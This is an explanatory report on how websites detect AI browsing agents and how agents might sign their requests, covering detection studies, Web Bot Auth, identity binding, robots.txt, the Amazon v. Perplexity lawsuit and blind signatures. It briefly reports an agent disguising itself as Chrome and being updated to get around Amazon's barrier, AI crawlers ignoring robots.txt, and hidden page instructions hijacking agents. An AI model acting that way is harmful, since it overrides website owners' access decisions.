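A website can gather evidence about a visitor before it sends a page. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference. Programs built on different networking software send different lists. *Whose Agent Are You?* identified three traditional crawlers without error from this handshake alone. Browsing agents are harder to tell apart because most use Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. The clearest difference in their handshakes was the order of preferred methods, which split six agents into two groups. The researchers think this order probably depends on the processor of the machine that runs the browser, so a website may learn more from it about where an agent runs than about which agent it is.

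Websites can also check the headers of each request as a second way to detect agents. Some automated browsers identify themselves there, while others send headers that contradict one another, for example by naming different browsers. In the same study, 89% of requests from the open-source agent Browser Use had headers indicating the request's purpose in combinations that ordinary browsers do not send.

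The timing of requests reflects how an agent works. Claude's agent sent requests quickly and at nearly the same pace in every trial, while Gemini's was slow but steady. ChatGPT's sent short bursts of requests separated by long pauses, perhaps while the model was reasoning or waiting for confirmation.

Scripts on the page can read the browser traits that make up an ordinary fingerprint. These traits work well for detecting some cloud agents but poorly for detecting an agent that runs in the customer's own browser. In Wang's study, almost all visits by Manus, a cloud agent owned by Meta, came from a Linux machine with 4 GB of memory and no detectable fonts, an unusual setup for a traveller's computer.

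Finally, scripts can record how the visitor types, scrolls and uses the mouse. The people in Wang's study left about 120 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, while the agents that typed left less than 10. Other agents pasted the text or filled the field directly. People moved the pointer continuously across the page, but the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

| Layer | When the website has it | Main weakness |
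|---|---|---|
| Connection handshake | Before the first page loads | Many agents use the same browser software |
| HTTP headers | With every request | The visitor's software writes them |
| Request timing | After many requests | Varies with the task and the network |
| Browser traits | Once scripts run | Agents in the same kind of browser look alike |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse events | As the visitor acts | Varies with the task and builds up slowly |

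### The FP-Agent experiment

In May 2026, Wang, Yash Vekaria and Zubair Shafiq of the University of California, Davis, published the first controlled comparison of browsing agents and people. They built a website with three tasks: filling in a form to book a flight, searching a shop for keyboards under $50 and putting three in the cart, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary. Each visit had its own random web address, so the researchers knew who had made it.

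The researchers tested seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each made 1,000 visits, divided among the tasks. The researchers also recruited 56 undergraduates, who did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 sessions. From each session they extracted 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. They trained a classifier, FP-Agent, to assign each session to one of the seven agents or to a human, using 80% of the sessions for training and the rest for testing.

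The researchers report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures of error. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Comet makes 120 visits to the railway's site. A detector labels 100 visits as Comet, and 90 of those labels are correct. Precision is 90/100, or 0.90, recall is 90/120, or 0.75, and F1 is about 0.82. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. When there are several kinds of visitor, researchers calculate F1 for each and average the results.

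FP-Agent's score was 0.82 when it used only browser traits, above 0.99 when it used only behaviour, and 1.00 when it used both.

Browser traits did worse because Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use had the same fingerprint when they ran on the researchers' Mac. Every Atlas visit came from that Mac, compared with only half of Claude's visits and a smaller share of Browser Use's. A classifier does best by labelling every visit with the shared fingerprint "Atlas", so it mislabels the other two agents whenever they run on the Mac. Collecting more visits would not help, because the fingerprint contains nothing that separates the three.

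No student had the same browser fingerprint as an agent, but Wang's team warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because the students and the agents used different computers.

The classifier separated the agents well by behaviour partly because its training data included them doing the same tasks. Its scores fell when the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

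| Evidence | All tasks in training | Forum task unseen | Flight task unseen | Shopping task unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Above 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Behaviour and browser traits | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The flight form has date pickers, menus and many short text fields, which the other tasks mostly lack. An agent's behaviour there may look unlike anything it did in the shop or the forum. Claude for Chrome filled fields without keystrokes in two tasks but typed in the forum, where the prompt asked for typing.

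The combined scores stayed much higher, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The agents ran on the same few machines in every task, so the classifier could recognise the machine when the behaviour was unfamiliar. Wang's team found that most agents' browser traits largely reflected the computers they ran on. A real website would get visits from Comet running on thousands of different computers.

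Detection also has to be fast, because a website can't stop a purchase once the agent has paid. The detection score based on behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished their tasks. With browser traits added, it levelled off after about one minute. That may be soon enough to stop an agent before it reaches the payment page, but not before it has read an article.

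### Adding evidence from the network

Dayeon Kang and four colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried to identify agents sooner by adding the handshake, headers and request timing. They first released their study, *Whose Agent Are You?*, in June 2026 and later revised it to cover newer models. They tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The three open-source agents ran on the same model so that differences between them came from the harness.

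The researchers built seven short pages meant to reveal differences in how agents read a page. One had a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel. Another asked a quiz question whose visible answers did not match the hidden labels in the page's code. Each agent made 30 trials, as did 30 human participants, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each. The researchers trained the classifier on 29 trials of each kind, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until it had classified every trial.

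The classifier reached an F1 of 0.74 using the handshake alone, 0.79 using headers and 0.85 using timing. It reached 1.00 using behaviour alone, and also using all four layers together, which gave 100% accuracy. The network-layer scores are averages, and individual agents varied widely. Browser Use scored 0.98 on its handshake, but Gemini's agent scored 0 on both handshake and headers, where its traffic was nearly identical to that of Claude's and ChatGPT's agents. The classifier could distinguish those three only by timing and behaviour.

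The network layers are most useful at the start of a visit, when there is little behaviour to examine. After three requests, the combined classifier already had an F1 above 0.6, which is far better than guessing among so many kinds of visitor. This would be a poor basis for refusing a customer, but a website could use it to decide whom to watch more closely. The researchers also suggest that a website could first show a page with nothing sensitive on it, then use the classification to choose what to show next.

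The test site may have made the agents easier to distinguish, which makes the perfect final score less impressive. Four of the six agents skipped the page with a delayed confirmation in all 30 trials, and only two clicked the button that appeared under the pointer. The behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened, so the classifier could partly rely on differences that would never appear on a railway's site.

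The human data have a similar problem. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them all use the same laptop, which the researchers owned. A classifier could therefore score well on "human" by recognising that laptop. When the researchers removed features that might reveal the source of the traffic, the F1 score for identifying humans from the handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Classifiers using behaviour still identified every participant as human, which is better evidence that people and agents differ.

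### Why existing detectors miss agents

Many websites already pay for bot detection, but it may not stop AI agents. Wang's team tested one widely used product, Cloudflare, by putting their site behind its free plan and turning on both of its controls for AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests associated with Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent, but these were side requests from the providers' servers, and blocking them didn't stop the agents. It fully stopped only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The researchers think Cloudflare probably blocked Manus because Manus had identified itself.

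FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but the comparison with Cloudflare's free product favours it. FP-Agent had trained on hundreds of visits by each agent to the same website, whereas Cloudflare's product has to work on millions of unfamiliar pages without blocking human visitors. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

Cloudflare has also changed its products since then. In July, its *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) introduced a separate category, available on the free plan, for agents that act on a person's behalf, including those that operate browsers. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare said its new defaults would keep agents and training crawlers off pages with advertisements to preserve those pages for human readers. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* gives 15 September 2026 as the starting date. In November,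 Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced further controls for personal agents, and sites can now set a different rule for each of the most popular ones. The spring result is therefore weak evidence of how many agents the current product would stop, though a rule for agents still works only on visitors that Cloudflare can recognise as agents.

Part of the difficulty comes from the labels detectors use. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three detectors each labelled 30% to 39% of these sessions as human. The fourth labelled them all as bots, though the researchers think it relied on features that happened to be missing from the agent's sessions.

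After the researchers added "agent" as a third label and retrained the detectors, the detectors recognised every agent session in the test data. Labelling agents as bots in the training data might also have caught them, but the railway could not then treat a customer's agent differently from a program that copies its timetable. The result covers only one agent set-up, and the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. To check whether the detectors had merely learned to tell CAPTCHAs from other tasks, the researchers removed features that depended on the task, such as typing speed, and the agent score did not change.

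### New and changing agents

FP-Agent and the Amherst classifier assign every visitor a label from a fixed list that includes "human", so they could label a new agent as human. Muse and Dots, for example, appeared months after Wang's team published its results. Neither study tested its classifier on an agent left out of the training data, so the near-perfect scores don't show how well the classifiers would handle new agents.

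Wang's team hopes that the differences between agents and people will also apply to new agents. All seven agents lacked continuous mouse movement, for example, and a new one built with similar tools probably would too. Such differences could be enough for a website that only wants to know whether a person is present, but a website that wants to admit one company's agent and refuse another's needs training data on both.

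Known agents change as well. Wang's team fixed the versions of the two open-source agents but could not fix those of the commercial ones, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during the study. The Amherst researchers expect their classifier to get worse as agents develop, and they did not test it on later versions. Both teams also expect some agents to imitate people more closely, deliberately or not.

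A detector therefore needs constant maintenance, much like a filter list, but its errors are harder to notice. Someone who sees an advertisement knows the blocker has missed it and can report it to EasyList's volunteers. When a detector mistakes an agent for a person, the railway sees only another customer. A detection company can compensate by running the popular agents itself and collecting fresh data after each update, but that does little to detect agents whose owners have modified the harness.

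### Mistaking people for agents

The human samples are small and narrow. Wang's participants were undergraduates at one university, and each supplied several sessions, so many of the people in the classifier's test had probably also supplied sessions for its training. Older people may type and scroll differently. People who use password managers fill in fields without typing, those who navigate by keyboard may leave no mouse track, and phones have no pointer. Detectors trained mainly on students with laptops could mistake some of these people for agents.

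A sample of 30 people is also too small to rule out a substantial error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 9.5% of people would still have about a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of flagging none of the 30. The perfect result from Amherst is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly one in ten, even if the participants represented the public perfectly.

Even a detector with much lower error rates can wrongly flag many people when most visitors are human. If the railway received 10,000 visits, 200 of them from agents, a detector that caught 99% of agents and wrongly flagged 1% of people would flag 198 agents and 98 people. About a third of the flagged visitors would be human. In Wang's experiment, by contrast, agents made more than nine-tenths of the visits, so almost every visitor flagged by the same detector would have been an agent.

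How much this matters depends on how the website treats the visitors it flags. The railway could ask them to confirm a purchase by email, which would take a wrongly flagged person a minute, or it could refuse the sale, which would leave that person without a ticket.

### Blocking useful automation

Even correct detection can do harm, because many automated browsers do useful work. Researchers use them to measure tracking and look for security holes, and many websites block them. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited the 10,000 most popular sites with Chromium and Firefox, running each browser both with a visible window and without one (headless mode). Headless Chromium received an error page indicating a block on 15.2% of sites, compared with 6.8% to 7.2% for the other three set-ups.

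Some of these errors had other causes, such as restrictions on visitors from certain countries. The researchers attributed the blocking to bot detection on 82% of the 1,554 sites that blocked at least one set-up. They found the signature of a known detection product on 59% of the sites, and inferred bot detection on another 23% because those sites treated the four set-ups differently.

Blocking depended much more on the company that delivered a site than on the site's popularity. At least one set-up was blocked on 37% of sites delivered by Cloudflare and 26% of those delivered by its competitor Akamai, but on only 5% of those hosted by Google. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free plans. Some of the blocking may therefore reflect a default that the website's owner never considered, which weakens the claim that detection gives websites control.

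These figures don't measure how often websites refuse personal agents. All the visits came from a single German data centre, and websites may be more likely to block such an address than a home connection. The researchers opened only homepages, while a shop may guard its login and payment pages more closely. They counted only explicit errors, so they missed sites that served a reduced page without an error. They also had no human visitors for comparison.

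Blocking already distorts research on the web, including research that helps protect users from tracking. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used automated browsers, and 83% did not discuss blocking. They cite earlier work in which automated visits missed up to 45% of the fingerprinting websites that real users encountered, largely because of bot detection and consent banners. A tracker on a site that blocks crawlers is therefore harder for researchers to find. Detection can also harm privacy more directly, because detection scripts often read the same traits as trackers.

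More accurate detection would not solve this problem. A university's crawler and a company copying a newspaper's archive may use the same browser and automation software and visit the same pages. Their traffic can show that both are automated, but a newspaper that wants to admit only the university needs to know who is behind each visit.

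## The case for agents that sign their requests

A newspaper in this position could ask each visitor to prove who sent it. Supporters of declared identity think this would give sites a better basis for controlling access than guessing from behaviour. Separating humans from automated visitors is often the wrong approach because, as Cloudflare points out, website owners want some bots and would rather not have some human visitors.

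A website that can recognise an honest agent can set rules for it. The railway might let a known agent search fares all day but sell it no more than four tickets at a time. If a booking goes wrong, the railway knows which company to contact. Rijo reports Cloudflare's view that a website should be able to serve users and hold them accountable in the same way whether they come directly or through an agent.

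Signing may also benefit agents. A presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, described agents as guilty by association. Anti-abuse systems focus heavily on detecting automation because so much abuse is automated, and they catch useful agents along with the rest. Blocking an agent that a website would have welcomed hurts both the user, who wants a task done, and the website, which wants customers.

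The older ways for an agent to declare its identity are weak. Anyone can copy the name in a User-Agent string. Cloud companies rent the same IP addresses to many customers and reassign them over time. An agent could use a secret password, but it would have to agree on one separately with every website it might visit. A cryptographic signature avoids these problems because any website can check it and only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

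### Provider, agent and legal person

A declared identity can name the company that supplies the agent, one particular running agent, or a legal person who answers for it.

If requests name only the agent's provider, the railway can still enforce many rules, such as admitting one company's agents and refusing another's. But all of a provider's customers share that identity, so if one of them starts buying up cheap seats, the railway can't restrict that customer without restricting everyone else who uses the same agent.

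*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The same agent can behave very differently in two sessions if the users give it different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as the provider's name, safety certificates or a record of past incidents. The researchers compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. The ID could also link an agent to any helper agents it creates, so that an investigator could trace a harmful task split among them.

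Such an ID is useful only if a website can rely on it. An attacker must not be able to alter it in transit, forge one in a provider's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. And the website must trust the issuer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also covers identifiers that show only that some AI agent is involved.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term identity binding for linking an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. Someone verifies the person's identity and then ties it to the agent, much as a vehicle registry ties a car to its driver. The researchers stress that binding does not require public disclosure. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone needs it for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An agent could also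 prove that a real person is responsible without revealing who, and anonymous tokens extend this approach.

Even confidential binding has drawbacks. Somebody has to collect the names, and thieves may steal them. People who fear exposure may be less willing to report wrongdoing or express unusual ideas, so the researchers don't think binding suits every use of agents. *IDs for AI Systems* likewise recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money or contact people.

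| What the identity names | What the railway can do | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Set one rule for all the provider's agents | Which customer is behind a visit |
| One running agent | Stop that agent and trace its actions | Who instructed it |
| Legal person | Seek a refund or go to court | Whether the person approved the action |

Some products do not fit into a single row. The controls Cloudflare announced in November include a Hashed User ID, a code that identifies one account behind a shared agent without revealing the user's name. According to Rijo, a website can use it to act against one abusive user without shutting out the agent's other customers.

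Knowing the legal person behind an agent does not settle who has to pay. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised. If an agent buys a first-class ticket for someone who asked for the cheapest fare, binding lets the railway identify whom to ask for the money, but a court may still have to decide whether that person owes it.

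### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is the most developed protocol for signing agents' requests, and in practice it mostly identifies providers. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google set out the version that an IETF working group is now developing.

A provider first generates two mathematically related keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot feasibly produce one. The provider publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a standard address on its own domain. For a provider at `agent.example`, the file would be at `https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.

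The agent then adds three headers to each request. Signature-Agent gives the location of the directory. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's creation and expiry times, and the key to use. Signature contains the signature itself.

The directory's address serves as the agent's identity, so a provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation with websites. It publishes the new key beside the old one, starts signing with the new key, and later removes the old one.

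### An example of a signed request

Suppose the agent from `agent.example` wants the railway's timetable at noon (UTC) on 5 December 2026. It might send the following request, in which the key's identifier and the signature are much shorter than real ones:

```
GET /timetable HTTP/1.1
Host: railway.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
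    created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
    keyid="k7Qx9d"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mB3vT8a=:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page. The label `sig` ties the three new headers together, since a request may carry several signatures. In the Signature-Input header, `@authority` means the domain the agent is contacting, here `railway.example`. The signature also covers the Signature-Agent header, so nobody can swap in another provider's address without invalidating the signature. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and the signature is valid for one minute. The `keyid` is a thumbprint computed from the public key, and the tag shows that the signature belongs to Web Bot Auth.

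To sign, the agent writes out the covered values and the details in Signature-Input in a standard format and runs the text through a signing algorithm with the private key. The railway reads the headers and looks for a stored copy of the key for `agent.example`. If it has none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks the key whose thumbprint matches. It then rebuilds the same text from the request, checks the signature against it with the public key, and confirms that the minute has not passed.

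When the railway checks the signature, it may find it valid, find it invalid, or be unable to decide, for instance because the provider's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise websites not to treat the undecided case as proof of either honesty or fraud.

What the signature covers determines which kinds of misuse it prevents. The table shows what would happen if someone altered or copied the example.

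| Misuse | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the copied headers to `bank.example` | Invalid | The signature covers the domain |
| Changing Signature-Agent to another provider | Invalid | The signature covers that header |
| Signing with a different key while naming `agent.example` | Undecided | The directory has no matching key |
| Reusing the headers after two minutes | Invalid | The signature has expired |
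| Reusing the headers within the minute to request `/buy` | Valid | The signature doesn't cover the page's path |

The last row shows a weakness of signatures that cover only the domain. Anyone who observes the signed request, such as the operator of an intermediate server, can reuse its signature for any page on the same site until the signature expires. Agents can prevent this by also signing the path and the request method, which indicates whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a form. To protect the contents of a form, such as the number of tickets, the agent also has to add a digest of the contents and sign it. These extra steps are optional because most automated traffic only reads pages.

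A short lifetime limits the damage from a copied signature. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether a signature has been used before, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can produce new signatures. The provider can only remove the key from its directory and wait for websites to update their stored copies. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for a day.

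### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key for a public key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

Anyone who controls a web domain can publish a key there, so a ticket tout can register a domain for a few dollars and sign every request correctly. Even a signature from a company the railway trusts does not show that the customer asked for the ticket. Otsuka and colleagues add that a credential verifies what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. If a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks an honest provider's agent, its signatures are still valid.

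A badly behaved operator can also evade a block on its signed identity by moving to a new address, which requires little more than a new domain name. An honest provider that changes address loses the reputation it has built up. Signatures are therefore much more useful for listing agents to admit than for listing agents to refuse. If the railway gives unfamiliar signers the same low limits as other unknown automated visitors, a tout gains nothing by switching to a new address.

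New honest providers then need a way to earn trust. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which a provider states its agent's name, a contact address, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The provider also states whether the agent fetches pages at a user's request or crawls on its own, and which robots.txt rules it follows. The provider fills in the card itself, and a valid signature does not prove that the card is accurate, so the railway learns only what the provider has promised.

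Another party could vet the providers, but this kind of vetting has failed before. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it had not, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek certification.

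Cloudflare already keeps a list of signers it has vetted. Its *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that generally acts for an end user, whose platform signs its requests, and that complies with Cloudflare's policy. Critics object to the power this gives one company. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but says the programme that makes them widely trusted is centralised and requires an application and a minimum volume of traffic. A small developer can produce a signature as good as Google's and still fail to get on the list. The protocol does not require such a list, and the railway could keep its own, but most websites will probably prefer to leave the work to the company that already filters their traffic.

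Signatures also do not yet show delegation, the permission that a user gives an agent and that the agent may pass on to another service. A user's agent and the cloud browser it rents can both sign the same request. The railway can then tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent allowed the browser to act for it or that the user allowed the purchase. In November, Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take this problem to standards bodies. Rijo notes that the company did not name the members.

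### Who signs today

Web Bot Auth is in use, but it is not a finished standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the IETF chartered a working group that October. The first working-group version of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) was approved on 1 September 2026, according to its IETF history page. It is intended to become a formal standard, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

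Companies began using the protocol well before then. According to Rijo, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which businesses use to run their own agents, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service and plans separate keys for customers. Until it introduces them, a website can recognise Amazon's service from the signature but not the business using it. Google calls its signing experimental and signs only some of its agent's requests. It advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and to treat signatures as extra evidence.

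On the receiving side, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Rijo lists the web host Vercel, the shopping platform Shopify and the login company Stytch among those that have added support. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build payment schemes for agents on the same foundation. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for agents, compares a signed identity to a passport, whose value depends on how many places accept it.

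Signing requests is harder for agents that run on the user's own computer. A provider that put its private key on millions of laptops could not keep it secret for long. It could instead have its servers sign each request, or give every installation its own key, but websites could then use that key to track the user. Cloudflare's November paper deals mainly with agents that run elsewhere and treats local ones separately.

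### Whether agents have a reason to sign

The main objection to relying on signing is that it is voluntary. Wang's team found that several well-known agents do not sign, and Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious actor might build and run an agent independently to avoid oversight. Meunier and Major accept this limitation and say they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

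Whether an honest provider signs its agents' requests depends on how websites treat signed agents. Suppose the railway's detector catches 60% of unsigned agents and turns them away, so an unsigned agent has a 40% chance of getting in. Signing raises that chance to 100% if the railway admits signed agents, and lowers it to zero if the railway refuses all agents. Voluntary signing should therefore work well on sites that admit some agents but poorly on sites that refuse them all.

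The example also shows why signatures don't replace detection. If the railway couldn't detect any unsigned agents, they would always get in and signing would bring no advantage. The railway can't refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a machine or has something to hide.

Websites can encourage agents to identify themselves without refusing those that don't. Chan and colleagues suggest that services such as payment systems could limit how fast agents without IDs may act, and that agents with IDs could skip CAPTCHAs. They cite HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, as an encouraging precedent. It became normal without a central authority forcing websites to adopt it, as people learned of its benefits and browser makers, search engines and other organisations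 pushed for it. Websites that didn't adopt it risked having browsers warn visitors away, and a few large companies that check signatures could put similar pressure on agents. The comparison is limited, however, because websites had little to lose by encrypting their pages, while agents that identify themselves may lose access.

### What happened to earlier voluntary signals

Robots.txt, a convention dating from 1994, is the closest precedent on the website's side. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the file on a university's websites and watched how 130 self-declared bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests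 ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that the voluntary system fails, but the university study also found noncompliance.

These results suggest that crawlers comply less when they have more to lose by complying. A crawler that obeys a rule to slow down can still collect the content later, but it gets nothing if it obeys a rule to stay out. Signatures would not change that, but they would make violations easier to attribute. A provider whose crawler is accused of ignoring the file can now reply that an impostor copied the crawler's name. A website that had logged valid signatures could show that requests for forbidden pages were signed with the provider's key.

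It is also unclear whether robots.txt applies to browsing agents. The file was designed for programs that crawl the web automatically, and an agent that opens one page because a user asked for it behaves more like a browser. Google's documentation, for example, says that its fetchers generally ignore the file when a user has requested the page. When an agent ignores robots.txt, its operator may therefore disagree with the website about whether the file applies.

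Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control offer a cleaner comparison because the two privacy headers are technically almost the same. Major browsers adopted Do Not Track around 2011, but companies never agreed on what websites had to do when they received it. In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn it on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertising groups responded that a default did not express a user's choice and that their members need not honour it. California passed a law in 2013 that made websites disclose how they responded to the signal but let them ignore it. The standards group closed in 2019 without finishing the standard because there was too little adoption to continue.

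Global Privacy Control appeared in 2020, after California had given residents a right to stop businesses selling their data. The state's regulations require covered businesses to treat the signal as a request to stop such sales. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado and several other states also require businesses to honour such signals, and from January 2027 a California law will require browsers to offer one.

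| Signal | Who sends it | Who is asked to act | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | Website | Crawler | Usually none, unless the website can detect and block the crawler |
| Do Not Track | User's browser | Website | Almost none |
| Global Privacy Control | User's browser | Website | Penalties in some US states |
| Web Bot Auth | Agent | Agent, by signing | Loss of access on sites that reward signing |

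Unlike Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control has a definite legal meaning and a regulator who can punish businesses for ignoring it. It is still not universal, since the rules apply only to certain businesses and places, and regulators have to find the violations.

A law requiring agents to identify themselves to websites would probably have similar limits. It could bind a company such as OpenAI or Google, which has a known address and money to lose, but it would do much less about someone abroad running a modified open-source harness. Existing disclosure rules, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and do not settle an agent's obligations to websites.

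### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US lawsuit has tested how much control existing law gives websites over AI agents. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that it had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised computer access, and a similar state law.

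Amazon complained that Comet's agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so Amazon could not tell it from a human customer. The company said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to stop, and that when it put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon argued that a business making purchases for customers should act openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. It pointed to food delivery apps, which do not hide from the restaurants they order from. It also said an unidentified agent in customers' accounts created security risks and could make shopping worse.

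Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and should have the same permissions. On this view, a customer who may log in and buy a kettle may also use software to do it, and the shop has no more right to know about the software than about the customer's choice of browser. Perplexity said that login details stayed on the user's device. It accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income, since an agent does not look at sponsored products, and of using legal threats to keep out a competitor to its own shopping assistant.

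Amazon and Perplexity each have a commercial interest in the principle they defend. Requiring agents to identify themselves would let Amazon exclude rivals, including ones its customers prefer. A right to stay hidden would let Perplexity use a shop's systems on terms the shop had refused, and ticket touts could claim the same right.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and she ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused her order later that month while it considered Perplexity's request for a longer pause.

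The judge's reasoning resembles that of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The Ninth Circuit held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told the service to stay out. Such a rule gives legal weight to a website's refusal but does not require every agent to identify itself. An agent that signed every request but kept returning after Amazon had told it to leave could therefore face much the same claim. If the rule survives, it would make hiding agents riskier for established companies without assuring them that websites will admit the agents they identify.

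## The case for anonymous tokens and sealed identity

A railway that limits each agent to 100 fare searches a day has to count the searches, but it doesn't have to know who is making them. Supporters of anonymous tokens think websites could enforce many of their other rules without identifying anyone either. They also worry about what websites will do with the extra information in a signed request. A website that can recognise each agent can stop an abusive one, but it can also shut out a competitor's agent, which is what Perplexity accuses Amazon of trying to do.

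An anonymous token is a proof of good standing that neither its issuer nor the website can trace to the holder. Some people want more accountability, so that someone cheated by an agent can take the person or company responsible to court. They propose a sealed identity, in which an official body records who is behind each agent and reveals the name only to a legal authority.

### How blind signing works

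An issuer that signed tokens in the ordinary way would see each one and could recognise it later if the railway passed it on. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, prevents this. The agent disguises a message, the issuer signs the disguised version, and the agent removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a message the issuer has never seen.

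A small example uses RSA, a common signature method. All the arithmetic is modulo 55, so only the remainder after dividing by 55 counts. The issuer publishes the modulus N = 55 and the exponent e = 3, and keeps the exponent d = 27 secret. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 27th power. Cubing the signature gives back the original number, so anyone can check it.

Suppose an agent wants a signature on the message 2.

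1. The agent picks a random blinding factor, 7, and keeps it secret. The cube of 7 is 343, which leaves 13. The agent multiplies 2 by 13 and sends the result, 26, to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the agent is entitled to a token. It raises 26 to the 27th power, which leaves 16, and returns 16.
3. The agent divides by 7 to remove the blinding factor. Modulo 55, this means multiplying by 8, because 7 × 8 = 56, which leaves 1. The agent calculates 16 × 8 = 128, which leaves 18.
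4. The agent gives the railway the message 2 and the signature 18. The railway cubes 18 to get 5,832, which leaves 2, so the signature is valid.

The blinding factor comes out cleanly because the agent cubed it before sending it. For a message *m* and a blinding factor *r*, the issuer calculates

(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r* (mod N)

and dividing by *r* leaves *m*ᵈ, the ordinary signature on *m*.

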